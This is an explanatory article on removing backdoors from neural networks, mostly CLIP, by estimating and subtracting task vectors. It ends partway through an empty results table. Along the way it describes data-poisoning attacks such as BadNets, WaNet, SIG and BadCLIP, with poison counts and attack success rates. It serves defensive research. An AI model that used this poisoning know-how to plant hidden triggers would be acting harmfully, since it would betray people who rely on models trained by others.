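# Removing backdoors from neural networks by estimating and subtracting a weight difference

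## Backdoors, task vectors and the idea of subtracting one

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as expected. Backdoors are a practical worry because most people who use large models download weights that somebody else trained or pay an outside company to do the training, and either supplier could have planted a backdoor. Retraining from scratch would remove it, but that is the expensive step the user wanted to avoid. One family of less expensive repairs edits the weights directly. The defender estimates the change in the weights that produces the hidden behaviour, then subtracts it.

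### How a few poisoned examples create a backdoor

Most attackers in this literature work through the training data. They copy some of the training images, add the trigger to each copy and give the copies a label of their own choosing, the target label. Training then runs as usual. Nothing in a poisoned image points to its new label except the trigger, so the network learns that the trigger means the target label. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, put the result in one line. For a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$,

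$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y),$$

where $f$ is the network, $B$ adds the trigger, and $c(y)$ is the label the attacker wants. In most experiments $c(y)$ is the same target label for every image.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) published the earliest attack of this kind in *BadNets*. They poisoned the training set of a traffic-sign detector with pictures of stop signs that had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them, and labelled these pictures "speed limit". The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the photo as a speed limit with 95% confidence. A customer who tests such a model on ordinary photos of signs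 will not find the backdoor, because none of the photos has the yellow square.

Gu and colleagues explain the attack by imagining two networks, one that reads signs and one that looks for the sticker, with a final layer that lets the sticker detector overrule the sign reader. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit both jobs into one set of weights. The hope behind subtraction is that the two jobs stay separate enough for one to be removed. The traffic-sign detectors gave an early hint of this separation, because three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. But finding neurons that react to a trigger does not show that the backdoor is a change in the weights that can be removed.

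An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned training examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recognition system with about 600,000 images in its data set, assuming the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. With 57 poisoned photos of faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses, they got the system to identify wearers of those sunglasses as the target person more than 90% of the time. A faint pattern spread over the whole photo needed 115 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time.

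Researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two measures. Clean accuracy (CA) is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, which for a classifier means giving the target label. A repair should bring ASR close to zero and leave CA unchanged. Both measures are needed to judge a repair, since wrecking the model also brings ASR to zero. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reserves "clean accuracy" for models without a backdoor and calls the same measurement on a backdoored model "backdoored accuracy".

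### CLIP and six attacks on it

Most experiments on subtracting backdoors use CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI published in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it works without any training on the classes. Users who want better accuracy on one task usually fine-tune the image encoder and leave the text encoder frozen. The image encoder comes in several sizes, including the small ViT-B/32 and the large ViT-L/14.

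CLIP is easy to backdoor. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tuned it on 500,000 image-caption pairs after poisoning 1,500 of them with a trigger in the image and the word "banana" in the caption. They repeated this with four different attacks. On ViT-L/14, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes, was 75.6% before the attacks and at least 74.8% after them. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.8% every time.

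Six attacks recur in the experiments. The settings below are the ones that Abdelraheem and colleagues used on CLIP.

- BadNets stamps a small patch on the image, here a square of random noise 16 pixels wide at a random position.
- Blended, which comes from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern into the whole image, here 80% original picture and 20% noise.
- WaNet bends the whole image with a slight, smooth warp. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from clean ones, WaNet misled them on 28% of the images, against less than 8% for each of four older triggers.
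- SIG overlays faint wave-shaped stripes. In the original version, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, the attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. The price is more poison: on handwritten digits the attack weakened fast once fewer than a fifth of the target class carried the signal.
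- BadCLIP uses a patch that the attacker has optimized against CLIP for the chosen target label.
- BadMerging also uses an optimized patch, built so that the backdoor survives when someone merges the infected model with clean ones.

Pawlak and colleagues distinguish "injected" triggers, which are fixed patterns that have no special effect on a model until it is poisoned, from "inherent" triggers, which are patches that the attacker optimizes to exploit weaknesses already in the pre-trained model. BadNets uses injected triggers, and BadMerging uses inherent ones. If part of a trigger's effect comes from the pre-trained weights, the difference between two fine-tuned versions of that model may not contain that part, so subtracting the difference may not remove it.

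Attacks have also become stronger since these six, so success against BadNets or Blended is now a weak test of a defence. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect ASR against nineteen defences with 0.3% of the training data poisoned and no loss of clean accuracy.

### Task vectors and what happened when researchers first subtracted them

The tool for subtraction comes from work that had nothing to do with backdoors. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, parameter by parameter:

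$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

If a weight stood at 0.50 before fine-tuning and at 0.53 after it, its entry in $\tau$ is 0.03. Task arithmetic then means editing a model by adding scaled task vectors to its weights,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\tau,$$

where the scaling coefficient $\alpha$ sets how far to go. Adding up the task vectors of several fine-tuned models gives one model with several skills, which is a common form of model merging. The sums make sense only between models of the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues tried them only on models that had started from the same pre-trained weights.

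Ilharco and colleagues negate a task vector by subtracting it from the *pre-trained* model. When $\alpha$ is 1, a weight that fine-tuning raised from 0.50 to 0.53 instead moves from 0.50 to 0.47, in the opposite direction. The resulting model should be worse at the task than a model that never trained on it. Subtracting the whole task vector from the fine-tuned model would only restore the pre-trained model.

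They tried this on eight image tasks, including recognizing car models, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each task they fine-tuned CLIP, computed the task vector and subtracted it, scaled by $\alpha$, from the original CLIP. They used ImageNet as a control to check that the model kept its other abilities, and chose the largest $\alpha$, up to 1, that preserved at least 95% of CLIP's original accuracy on ImageNet.

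The text experiment followed the same plan. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is how badly a model predicts what comes next (lower is better). They used the largest $\alpha$ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same size and tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to get the task wrong.

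| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy on the eight tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy on ImageNet | GPT-2 Large, toxic outputs | GPT-2 Large, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The small losses on the controls are weak evidence by themselves, because the rule for choosing $\alpha$ guaranteed them. The stronger evidence is that subtracting a random vector lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet just as much but barely changed its accuracy on the eight tasks, so the direction of the task vector does encode the skill. How much of a skill subtraction removes varies a lot. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on a set of everyday scenes. Subtraction also removed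 less from smaller models. For example, GPT-2 Small went from 3.7% toxic outputs to 2.5%.

Gradient ascent can work better than it does in the table. In an appendix to the same work, Ilharco and colleagues moved the CLIP weights only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model and got a better trade-off between forgetting and control accuracy than with negation. People who want to remove backdoors usually give this result too little attention.

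The other suggests that negation should work poorly on backdoors. Negation worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had brought a large gain, and they concluded that a behaviour is harder to remove when the model already shows it strongly. A backdoored model with an ASR of 99% is such a model, since further training on the trigger has almost nothing left to improve. Yet negation mostly worked on backdoors in the CLIP experiments of Abdelraheem and colleagues, who credit weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs.

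### Three weight differences under one name

Researchers extend the idea to backdoors by treating the backdoor as one more task with its own vector. CLIP's pre-trained weights are public, so a defender can subtract them from the backdoored weights to get the complete change since pre-training, but that change contains the clean skill as well as the backdoor. In one experiment by Abdelraheem and colleagues, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, rose from 62.5% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after fine-tuning on partly poisoned data. Subtracting the complete change would remove the backdoor but also those 26 points of accuracy. The defender needs a vector that contains the backdoor and little else, and researchers have proposed three weight differences for this purpose.

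Pawlak and colleagues define the backdoor vector as the backdoored model minus a clean one:

$$\theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

The vector is the difference in weights between a backdoored model and a clean one, both trained on the same task from the same pre-trained weights. Adding growing multiples of it to the clean model raised the attack success rate (ASR) sharply while accuracy on clean images held steady, which is good evidence that the vector carries the backdoor. It is a research tool, because a defender who had the clean model would use that and discard the backdoored one. Only attackers, researchers, and defenders who have planted a backdoor themselves to study it can compute this difference.

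What a defender can compute for an unwanted backdoor is the difference that Abdelraheem and colleagues use. They train the backdoored model a little further, on nothing but triggered images with the attacker's target label, and take the change:

$$\hat\tau = \theta_{\text{further trained}} - \theta_{\text{backdoored}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \alpha\hat\tau.$$

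The extra training strengthens the behaviour the defender wants to remove, to find the direction in which the weights change. The defender then moves the backdoored model's weights in the opposite direction. This is the negation method of Ilharco and colleagues, with the backdoored model in place of the pre-trained one. There is no proof that the estimated direction matches the difference between the backdoored model and its clean twin. Strengthening a backdoor may change the weights in a different direction from planting it. The two vectors can also differ in length, which is one reason why $\alpha$ needs tuning.

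Quantized models allow for another difference. Quantization rounds a model's weights to a few bits each, so that the model needs less memory, and some attackers prepare the weights in such a way that the rounding itself switches the backdoor on. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, take the quantized weights minus the full-precision weights,

$$\delta = Q(W) - W,$$

subtract a multiple of $\delta$ from the full-precision weights, and quantize the result. Anyone who holds the model can compute $\delta$ by quantizing it once, with no trigger and no training. The reach of the method is narrow in return. Yang and colleagues make no promise about ordinary backdoors, which already work at full precision and so do not owe their existence to the rounding.

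A "backdoor direction" can also come from activations, the values a network computes on the way to its output, rather than from a weight difference. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a repair for language models that also edits the weights, but it finds its direction by comparing the average activations on triggered inputs with the average on ordinary ones.

### What the defender has to work with

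All of these repairs require access to the weights, so someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use them. Which repair is possible depends on what else the defender has. Abdelraheem and colleagues distinguish two situations.

In one setting, the defender knows the trigger, usually because someone has discovered the attack and described it. The defender can then build a forget set, a small collection of triggered examples used to estimate the vector. The forget sets tested had 1,500 or 2,000 examples, while other defences that fine-tune CLIP on clean data used 100,000.

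In the other, the defender has only some clean data and does not know what the trigger looks like. The defender then cannot train further on triggered images without first finding a substitute, such as a trigger reconstructed from the model itself. Without real triggered inputs, the defender also cannot measure ASR, and so cannot check whether the subtraction worked. This problem affects the procedure of Yang and colleagues even though its vector needs no trigger. They pick the $\alpha$ with the lowest ASR "if attack samples are available", and a defender without such samples can only confirm that clean accuracy has held up. Pawlak and colleagues consider a defender who knows even less. This defender merges models from strangers, has seen none of the training data, and cannot say whether any of the models has a backdoor.

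## Can the backdoor be separated from the clean skill?

Subtraction works only if some change in the weights strongly affects the model's behavior on triggered inputs and barely affects it on clean ones. Such a change is not guaranteed to exist. For CLIP, there is good evidence that it often does, but also some evidence that gives defenders reason to be cautious.

### What subtraction does to a clean input

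Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one output of the model, such as its score for one class. If the weights move only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion predicts the new output:

$$f(x;\theta-\alpha\tau)\approx f(x;\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\tau.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ measures how strongly the output on $x$ responds to each weight. The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $\tau$ and adds the results. If the sum is zero, the two vectors are orthogonal, and subtracting $\tau$ leaves the output on $x$ unchanged to first order.

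The defender wants a $\tau$ that is orthogonal to the gradients on clean inputs and far from orthogonal to those on triggered inputs. Near-orthogonality to the clean gradients is enough, because a classifier outputs only its highest-scoring class, and a small shift in the scores seldom changes which class that is. But $\alpha$ multiplies the shift, so an error in $\tau$ that is harmless at a small $\alpha$ can ruin the model at a large one.

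Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with weights (1, 2), where clean inputs use only $x_1$ and the trigger acts only through $x_2$. The ideal vector to subtract is (0, 1). Subtracting it with $\alpha=2$ changes the weights to (1, 0), which removes the backdoor and leaves the clean skill unchanged.

Suppose the defender's estimate is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length as the ideal but points about 37 degrees away from it. Cancelling the trigger takes $\alpha=2.5$, because $2-2.5\times0.8=0$. The first weight then becomes $1-2.5\times0.6=-0.5$, so the model gets clean inputs backwards. With $\alpha=1$, the weights are 0.4 and 1.2, so 60% of the clean skill is gone and 60% of the backdoor remains. No value of $\alpha$ gives a good repair, because $\alpha$ only changes how far the weights move along the estimated direction.

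### Weight disentanglement and how to measure it

The toy model is linear, so the expansion is exact for it. Real networks are not linear, and Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, stated the required property without assuming that they are. Take several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and write $D_t$ for the inputs of task $t$. A model with pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ has weight disentanglement for the task vectors $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_T$ if

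$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_{s}\alpha_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

On each task's inputs, the model with all the vectors added behaves as if it had received only that task's vector.

Abdelraheem and colleagues apply this to backdoors by treating clean images and triggered images as inputs to two tasks. The clean task has vector $\tau_c$ and the trigger task has vector $\tau_t$. They hypothesize that vision models like CLIP satisfy the equation for common attacks. If so, subtracting $\tau_t$ cannot change the model's output on clean images.

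A defender only needs the trigger vector to have no effect on clean images. Taken literally, the equation also implies that $\tau_c$ has no effect on triggered images, so the repaired model would classify a triggered photo as the original CLIP would, without the benefit of fine-tuning. A defender would rather have the new skill work on those photos too. Attack success rate (ASR) is the same in both cases, because neither answer is the attacker's label.

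Exact disentanglement is too much to expect, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of it. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\in D_i}\big[\,\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i)\neq\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\,\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label. For each task, one counts how often adding the other task's vector changes the prediction. The sum runs from 0, for no interference, to 2. The correct labels play no part in it, so a model can have a low error and still be bad at both tasks.

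On CLIP ViT-B/32, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the error was low close to the pre-trained weights and rose once both coefficients went above 1. This suggests that large values of $\alpha$ are risky. A defender with a poor estimate has to subtract more of it, and the further the weights move, the less reason there is to expect the two behaviours to stay separate.

Disentanglement also seems to depend on pre-training. In the same work, the researchers fine-tuned vision transformers starting from random weights. With ViT-B/32, the fine-tuned networks averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the network that received the sum of their vectors scored only 5.5%, close to the 5.3% scored by an untrained network. Subtraction therefore may not work as well on a network poisoned while training from scratch as it does on CLIP.

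### Why linearized models forget more cleanly

Fine-tuning changes CLIP enough that the terms left out of the first-order expansion matter, so the expansion doesn't fully explain why task vectors work. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary task vectors to the first-order approximation of CLIP instead of CLIP itself. With the vectors of all eight tasks added, average accuracy on ViT-B/32 was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real network. The orthogonality argument therefore describes what happens in CLIP only approximately.

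The linear approximation was better at forgetting, however. In the negation test of Ilharco and colleagues, with the same 95% floor on ImageNet accuracy, average accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten fell from 48.4% to 24.0% in the real network and to 14.8% in the approximation. When the approximation itself was fine-tuned from the start, so that the vectors suited it, accuracy fell to 10.9%.

A second-order expansion suggests why. Adding two vectors to an ordinary network changes the output by an amount that includes the term $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\tau_1^\top H\tau_2$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. This term makes the effect of one vector depend on how much of the other is present. In a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so each vector has the same effect whether or not the other is there.

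That still leaves the dot product between a vector and the gradients on another task's inputs. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that linearization does nothing to make it zero. They add the requirement explicitly:

$$\tau_t\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ from another task.}$$

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a linearized model this condition is equivalent to disentanglement between the tasks. A backdoor vector must meet the same condition on clean images.

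Recent methods try to satisfy this condition during fine-tuning. Iurada and colleagues update only the 1% to 10% of weights to which the output is least sensitive. If the gradient is close to zero at those weights, its dot product with the weight change is also close to zero. The method is useful because different tasks largely share the same insensitive weights. When they used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10% of the weights and removed them, the model kept its accuracy on the other tasks as well.

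Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalize the interference directly. In a linearized model, adding $\alpha\tau$ changes the outputs on an input $x$ by a squared distance of

$$\alpha^2\lVert J(x)\tau\rVert^2,$$

where $J(x)$ stacks the gradients of all the outputs. Averaging over a task's inputs gives $\alpha^2\tau^\top G\tau$, with a matrix $G$ that one can compute once and then share in place of the data. The full matrix would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so they approximate it layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices. In the same negation test on CLIP, this penalty produced the most complete forgetting.

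| How the task vector was trained | ViT-B/32, tasks to forget | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, tasks to forget | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector subtracted | 48.4% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.5% | 18.1% | 72.4% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 9.3% | 60.5% | 7.5% | 72.1% |
| Updating insensitive weights only | 11.0% | 60.7% | 10.7% | 73.6% |
| Linearized, with interference penalty | 3.4% | 62.4% | 3.5% | 72.6% |

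Liu and colleagues use a penalty that needs no information about other tasks. It pushes the columns of each layer's weight change to be orthogonal to one another, which tends to make different tasks' vectors orthogonal too. The gains in forgetting are smaller. With ordinary fine-tuning on ViT-B/32, accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten fell to 18.6% with the penalty and 25.1% without it. With linearized fine-tuning, the penalty made almost no difference.

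Their theory is more useful here than their method. They prove that a linearized model is disentangled if the two tasks rely on different internal features, and they show that this guarantee fails if the tasks share any. They also report that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular to each other, and take this as a sign that CLIP keeps its features separate. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular.

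None of these experiments involved a backdoor. The methods shape a vector during training. The defender can't control how the attacker trained the model, but does control the extra training on triggered images that produces the estimate. The penalty of Porrello and colleagues seems well suited to that step, because a defender with some clean images could compute $G$ from them and discourage any component of the vector that affects clean inputs. This would require little data or time. For their eight tasks, 128 images per task were enough, and the whole computation took about four minutes.

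The gains are also mostly limited to images. When Iurada and colleagues repeated the forgetting experiment on the language model T5-Base, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten from 53.5% to 40.1%. Their own method did best of those they compared, but lowered it only to 38.5%.

### When negation provably works

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how two tasks must be related for negation to succeed. They prove their theorems for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, without assuming that it is linear. Each task is a yes-or-no question about an input whose tokens point to "yes", point to "no" or are irrelevant. The answer is the one that more tokens point to. They measure the relation between two tasks by the dot product of the patterns that determine their answers, which is zero if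 the tasks are unrelated, positive if they are aligned and negative if they contradict each other.

The edited model is $\theta_0+\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2$, and the aim is to do well on task 1 and badly on task 2. The theorem gives conditions on $\lambda$ that are sufficient for this:

- If the tasks are unrelated, $\lambda$ may be zero or negative.
- If they contradict each other, $\lambda$ must be negative and within a limited range. The more strongly they conflict, the narrower the range.
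- If they are aligned, the theorem covers only weak alignment, and then $\lambda$ must be zero or slightly positive. In other words, one leaves $\tau_2$ out or adds a little of it, and does not subtract it at all.

The bound on the error in task 1 grows with the size of $\lambda$, so one can subtract too much even when the tasks are unrelated.

A backdoored model already contains the trigger vector. If its weights really are $\theta_0+\tau_c+\tau_t$, subtracting $\alpha\tau_t$ leaves $\tau_t$ with coefficient $\lambda=1-\alpha$. For an unrelated trigger, the guarantee therefore begins at $\alpha=1$, when the defender has removed the whole vector. This assumes that the defender has estimated the vector's direction and length correctly, which the theorem does not address.

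Li and colleagues tested the three cases on a larger vision transformer that classified digits as odd or even. The digits were red or green, and the researchers varied how colour was related to parity to make two versions of the task aligned, contradictory or nearly unrelated. For each pair, they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the tasks.

| Relation between the tasks | Best $\lambda$ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
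|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0.0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

In the aligned case, the best choice was to do nothing. The model still scored 90.5% on the task it was meant to forget, because learning the first task had taught it the second.

The same kind of spillover occurred in the language model Phi-1.5. Li and colleagues trained the model on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37% for that book and 35% for the second Harry Potter book, but by only 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

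These conditions should favour separation for most standard attacks. Detecting a square of random noise has little to do with recognizing animals or scenes, so the two tasks are nearly unrelated. They also conflict rather than align, because the clean skill and the backdoor require different labels for a photo of a dog with the trigger on it. A trigger built from features that the model already uses to recognize the target class would be harder to separate, because subtracting that backdoor could easily damage the model's ability to recognize that class.

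### The disentanglement test on backdoored CLIP

Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 models on poisoned data, keeping the text encoder frozen, and measured the disentanglement error. They used three data sets (CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SUN397, which contains photos of scenes) and three attacks (BadNets, Blended and WaNet), and put the trigger on 3% of the training images.

The test needs a trigger vector and a clean vector. For the first, they took their usual estimate $\hat\tau_t$ from further training on triggered images and looked for the coefficient $\alpha^*$ that brought ASR to zero. The trigger vector is $\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$. The clean vector is whatever remains of the total change since pre-training:

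$$\hat\tau_c=(\theta_b-\theta_{\text{pre}})-\alpha^*\hat\tau_t,$$

where $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights. When they plotted the error for different multiples of the two vectors, a large area in the middle of each plot had a low error. They take this as confirmation of their hypothesis.

The test is weaker than it looks because of how the clean vector is defined. When both coefficients are 1, the two vectors add up to the total change, so the combined model is the backdoored model. Adding the clean vector alone gives $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\hat\tau_c=\theta_b-\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$, which is the repaired model. At this point, the clean half of the error therefore counts how many clean images the repaired and backdoored models label differently. A low count means that the repair did little harm to clean images, which the researchers already knew from measuring clean accuracy (CA). The procedure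 also requires an $\alpha^*$ that is already known to remove the backdoor, so it cannot predict whether a removal will succeed.

The other half, which is more informative, compares the backdoored model with $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$, the original CLIP plus the trigger vector, on triggered images. The definition doesn't guarantee that these two agree. If they do, the vector can plant the backdoor in a model that never had it, which is good evidence that the vector carries the backdoor. The definition doesn't guarantee the low errors at other coefficients either.

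A stronger test would take the clean vector from a separate model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Pawlak and colleagues trained such a model, but their result applies to the difference between the two models, not to a vector estimated by further training.

The clean half of the error is useful in practice because measuring it requires no correct labels. A defender who has only unlabelled clean images can subtract a candidate vector and count how many predictions change.

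### Vectors that transfer between data sets

Abdelraheem and colleagues provide better evidence by estimating trigger vectors on a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracting them from different models, which had been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 or SUN397 and poisoned with the same attack. The CIFAR-100 models had the same trigger and target label, "orange", as the ImageNet model. The SUN397 models had the same trigger but a different target label, "river".

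| Attack | Model repaired | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 84.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| BadNets | SUN397 | 74.8% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 1.0% |
| Blended | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 84.5% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Blended | SUN397 | 74.8% | 62.9% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 87.4% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | SUN397 | 74.9% | 73.8% | 99.8% | 1.7% |

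This test is not circular, because the vector comes from a different model with different clean data. If the vector had mostly encoded ImageNet skills, subtracting it should not have removed a backdoor from a model that classifies scenes. In five of the six cases, clean accuracy was at most about 1.4 points lower than with a vector estimated on the model's own data. On SUN397, a vector estimated with "orange" as the target label disabled a backdoor whose target was "river", which suggests that much of the vector encodes the response to the trigger and not just a push towards one label.

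The exception is Blended on SUN397, where clean accuracy fell from 74.81% to 62.91%. Abdelraheem and colleagues report this as keeping 84% of the clean accuracy, but that makes the result look better than it is, because CLIP scored 61.46% on SUN397 before any fine-tuning. The model kept fewer than 2 of the roughly 13 points it had gained from training, so its owner would have lost little by going back to the original CLIP, which has no backdoor. A vector estimated on SUN397 itself left clean accuracy at 73.36% and brought ASR to zero. The backdoor in this model could therefore be separated from the clean skill, but the borrowed vector failed to do so because, in terms of the two-weight example, it pointed partly in the wrong direction.

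All of these models started from the same pre-trained CLIP, so the experiment does not show that a vector would carry over to a model with a different starting point.

The researchers also varied the proportion of clean images in the forget set. On all three data sets, a larger share of triggered images gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and ASR, even though clean images might have helped by teaching the model to connect the target label with the trigger alone. This fits the geometric picture. Training on clean images strengthens the clean skill, so the resulting vector contains some of that skill, and subtracting the vector removes it.

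The mixing experiment shows which forget set gives the cleaner estimate, but it doesn't show that the best estimate contains no clean skill. The BadNets and Blended repairs on CIFAR-100 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, which suggests that even the best estimate contains some.

### Where backdoors sit inside CLIP

Other work examines which parts of the network a backdoor changes. In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split CLIP's representation of an image into contributions from individual components, mainly attention heads, which move information between parts of the image, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each part separately. They found that attacks using a small patch mainly affect attention heads in the last layer, while attacks that alter the whole image mainly affect MLPs across several late layers.

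This is partly encouraging for subtraction, because a patch attack leaves some attention heads in the last layer uninfected, and some still perform their original function, such as representing colour or location. But the infected heads and MLPs are part of the normal model, so a defender cannot simply remove them.

A clean subtraction may still be possible when two behaviours share a component. One attention head contains many weights, and both behaviours can depend on it while using different combinations of them. Subtraction depends on the angle between the behaviours' directions in weight space, whereas He and colleagues studied where in the network the behaviours are located.

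A backdoor's location alone does not predict how easy it is to subtract, so this difference is not enough to explain the poor Blended result. Blended alters the whole image, so its backdoor should be spread over several layers, but the same reasoning applies to WaNet, whose vectors transferred better than those of any other attack in the table.

The type of attack matters for defences in general. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 12 defences against 14 attacks and found that existing defences often fail on certain attacks. To find out why, they scored each attack for orthogonality and linearity on ResNet-18, a much smaller network than CLIP. Subtraction may therefore fail against one attack even if it has succeeded against another.

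### Backdoors that build on what the model already has

The backdoor is also harder to separate when the trigger gets part of its effect from the pre-trained weights, as inherent triggers do. Suppose the second weight in the two-weight model was 0.5 before the attack and poisoning raised it to 2. The weight difference is then (0, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves the trigger with a weight of 0.5. The defender can subtract more in the same direction, but that 0.5 may have served a legitimate purpose in the original model.

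Abdelraheem and colleagues found something similar with SIG, the attack that overlays faint stripes. They had poisoned CLIP to classify striped images as "banana", then reconstructed a trigger from the backdoored model without using the real one. The model classified every image with the reconstructed trigger as "television". The unpoisoned CLIP did the same, so the bias was there before the attack. They conclude that backdoors may sometimes amplify existing biases instead of adding new behaviour.

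The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The bias concerned a reconstructed pattern and the wrong label, so it mainly shows that a reconstruction can lead the defender to a weakness other than the backdoor. For the real stripes, the researchers report an ASR of 0.00% on the unpoisoned model and 99.01% on the poisoned one. They also report 0.00% for unpoisoned CLIP ViT-L/14 under BadCLIP, although the attacker optimizes that patch against CLIP. In both cases, poisoning turned the trigger into a working backdoor.

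An ASR of zero does not prove that the original model ignores the trigger, because the trigger could raise the target label's score without making it the highest. Poisoning would then need to raise the score less. Comparing the unpoisoned model's scores for the target label on the same images with and without the real trigger would settle this. Abdelraheem and colleagues instead compared the clean model's scores with the backdoored model's, to identify the attacker's label. "Banana" showed the largest shift, which confirms that the poisoning changed the response to the trigger but does not show how much the original model already responded to it.

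## Estimating the vector from triggered examples

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to any image to make as many triggered examples as needed. Abdelraheem and colleagues rely on this for their main repair, TBAR ("Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic").

### The procedure

1. Take a small set of ordinary images, add the trigger to each one and label them all with the attacker's target label. This is the forget set.
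2. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on the forget set and nothing else.
3. Subtract the suspect model's weights from the copy's weights. The difference is the estimated vector $\hat\tau$.
4. Try a range of scaling coefficients $\alpha$ on a validation set, pick the best, and subtract $\alpha\hat\tau$ from the suspect model.

The defender then deletes the copy. They do not need the attacker's poisoned files. In the experiments, the forget set contained none of the images used to plant the backdoor.

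Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the procedure on single-task classifiers and on complete CLIP models poisoned through image captions. In both cases they trained the copy with the same settings used to train the backdoored model.

| Setting | Single-task classifiers | CLIP poisoned through captions |
|---|---|---|
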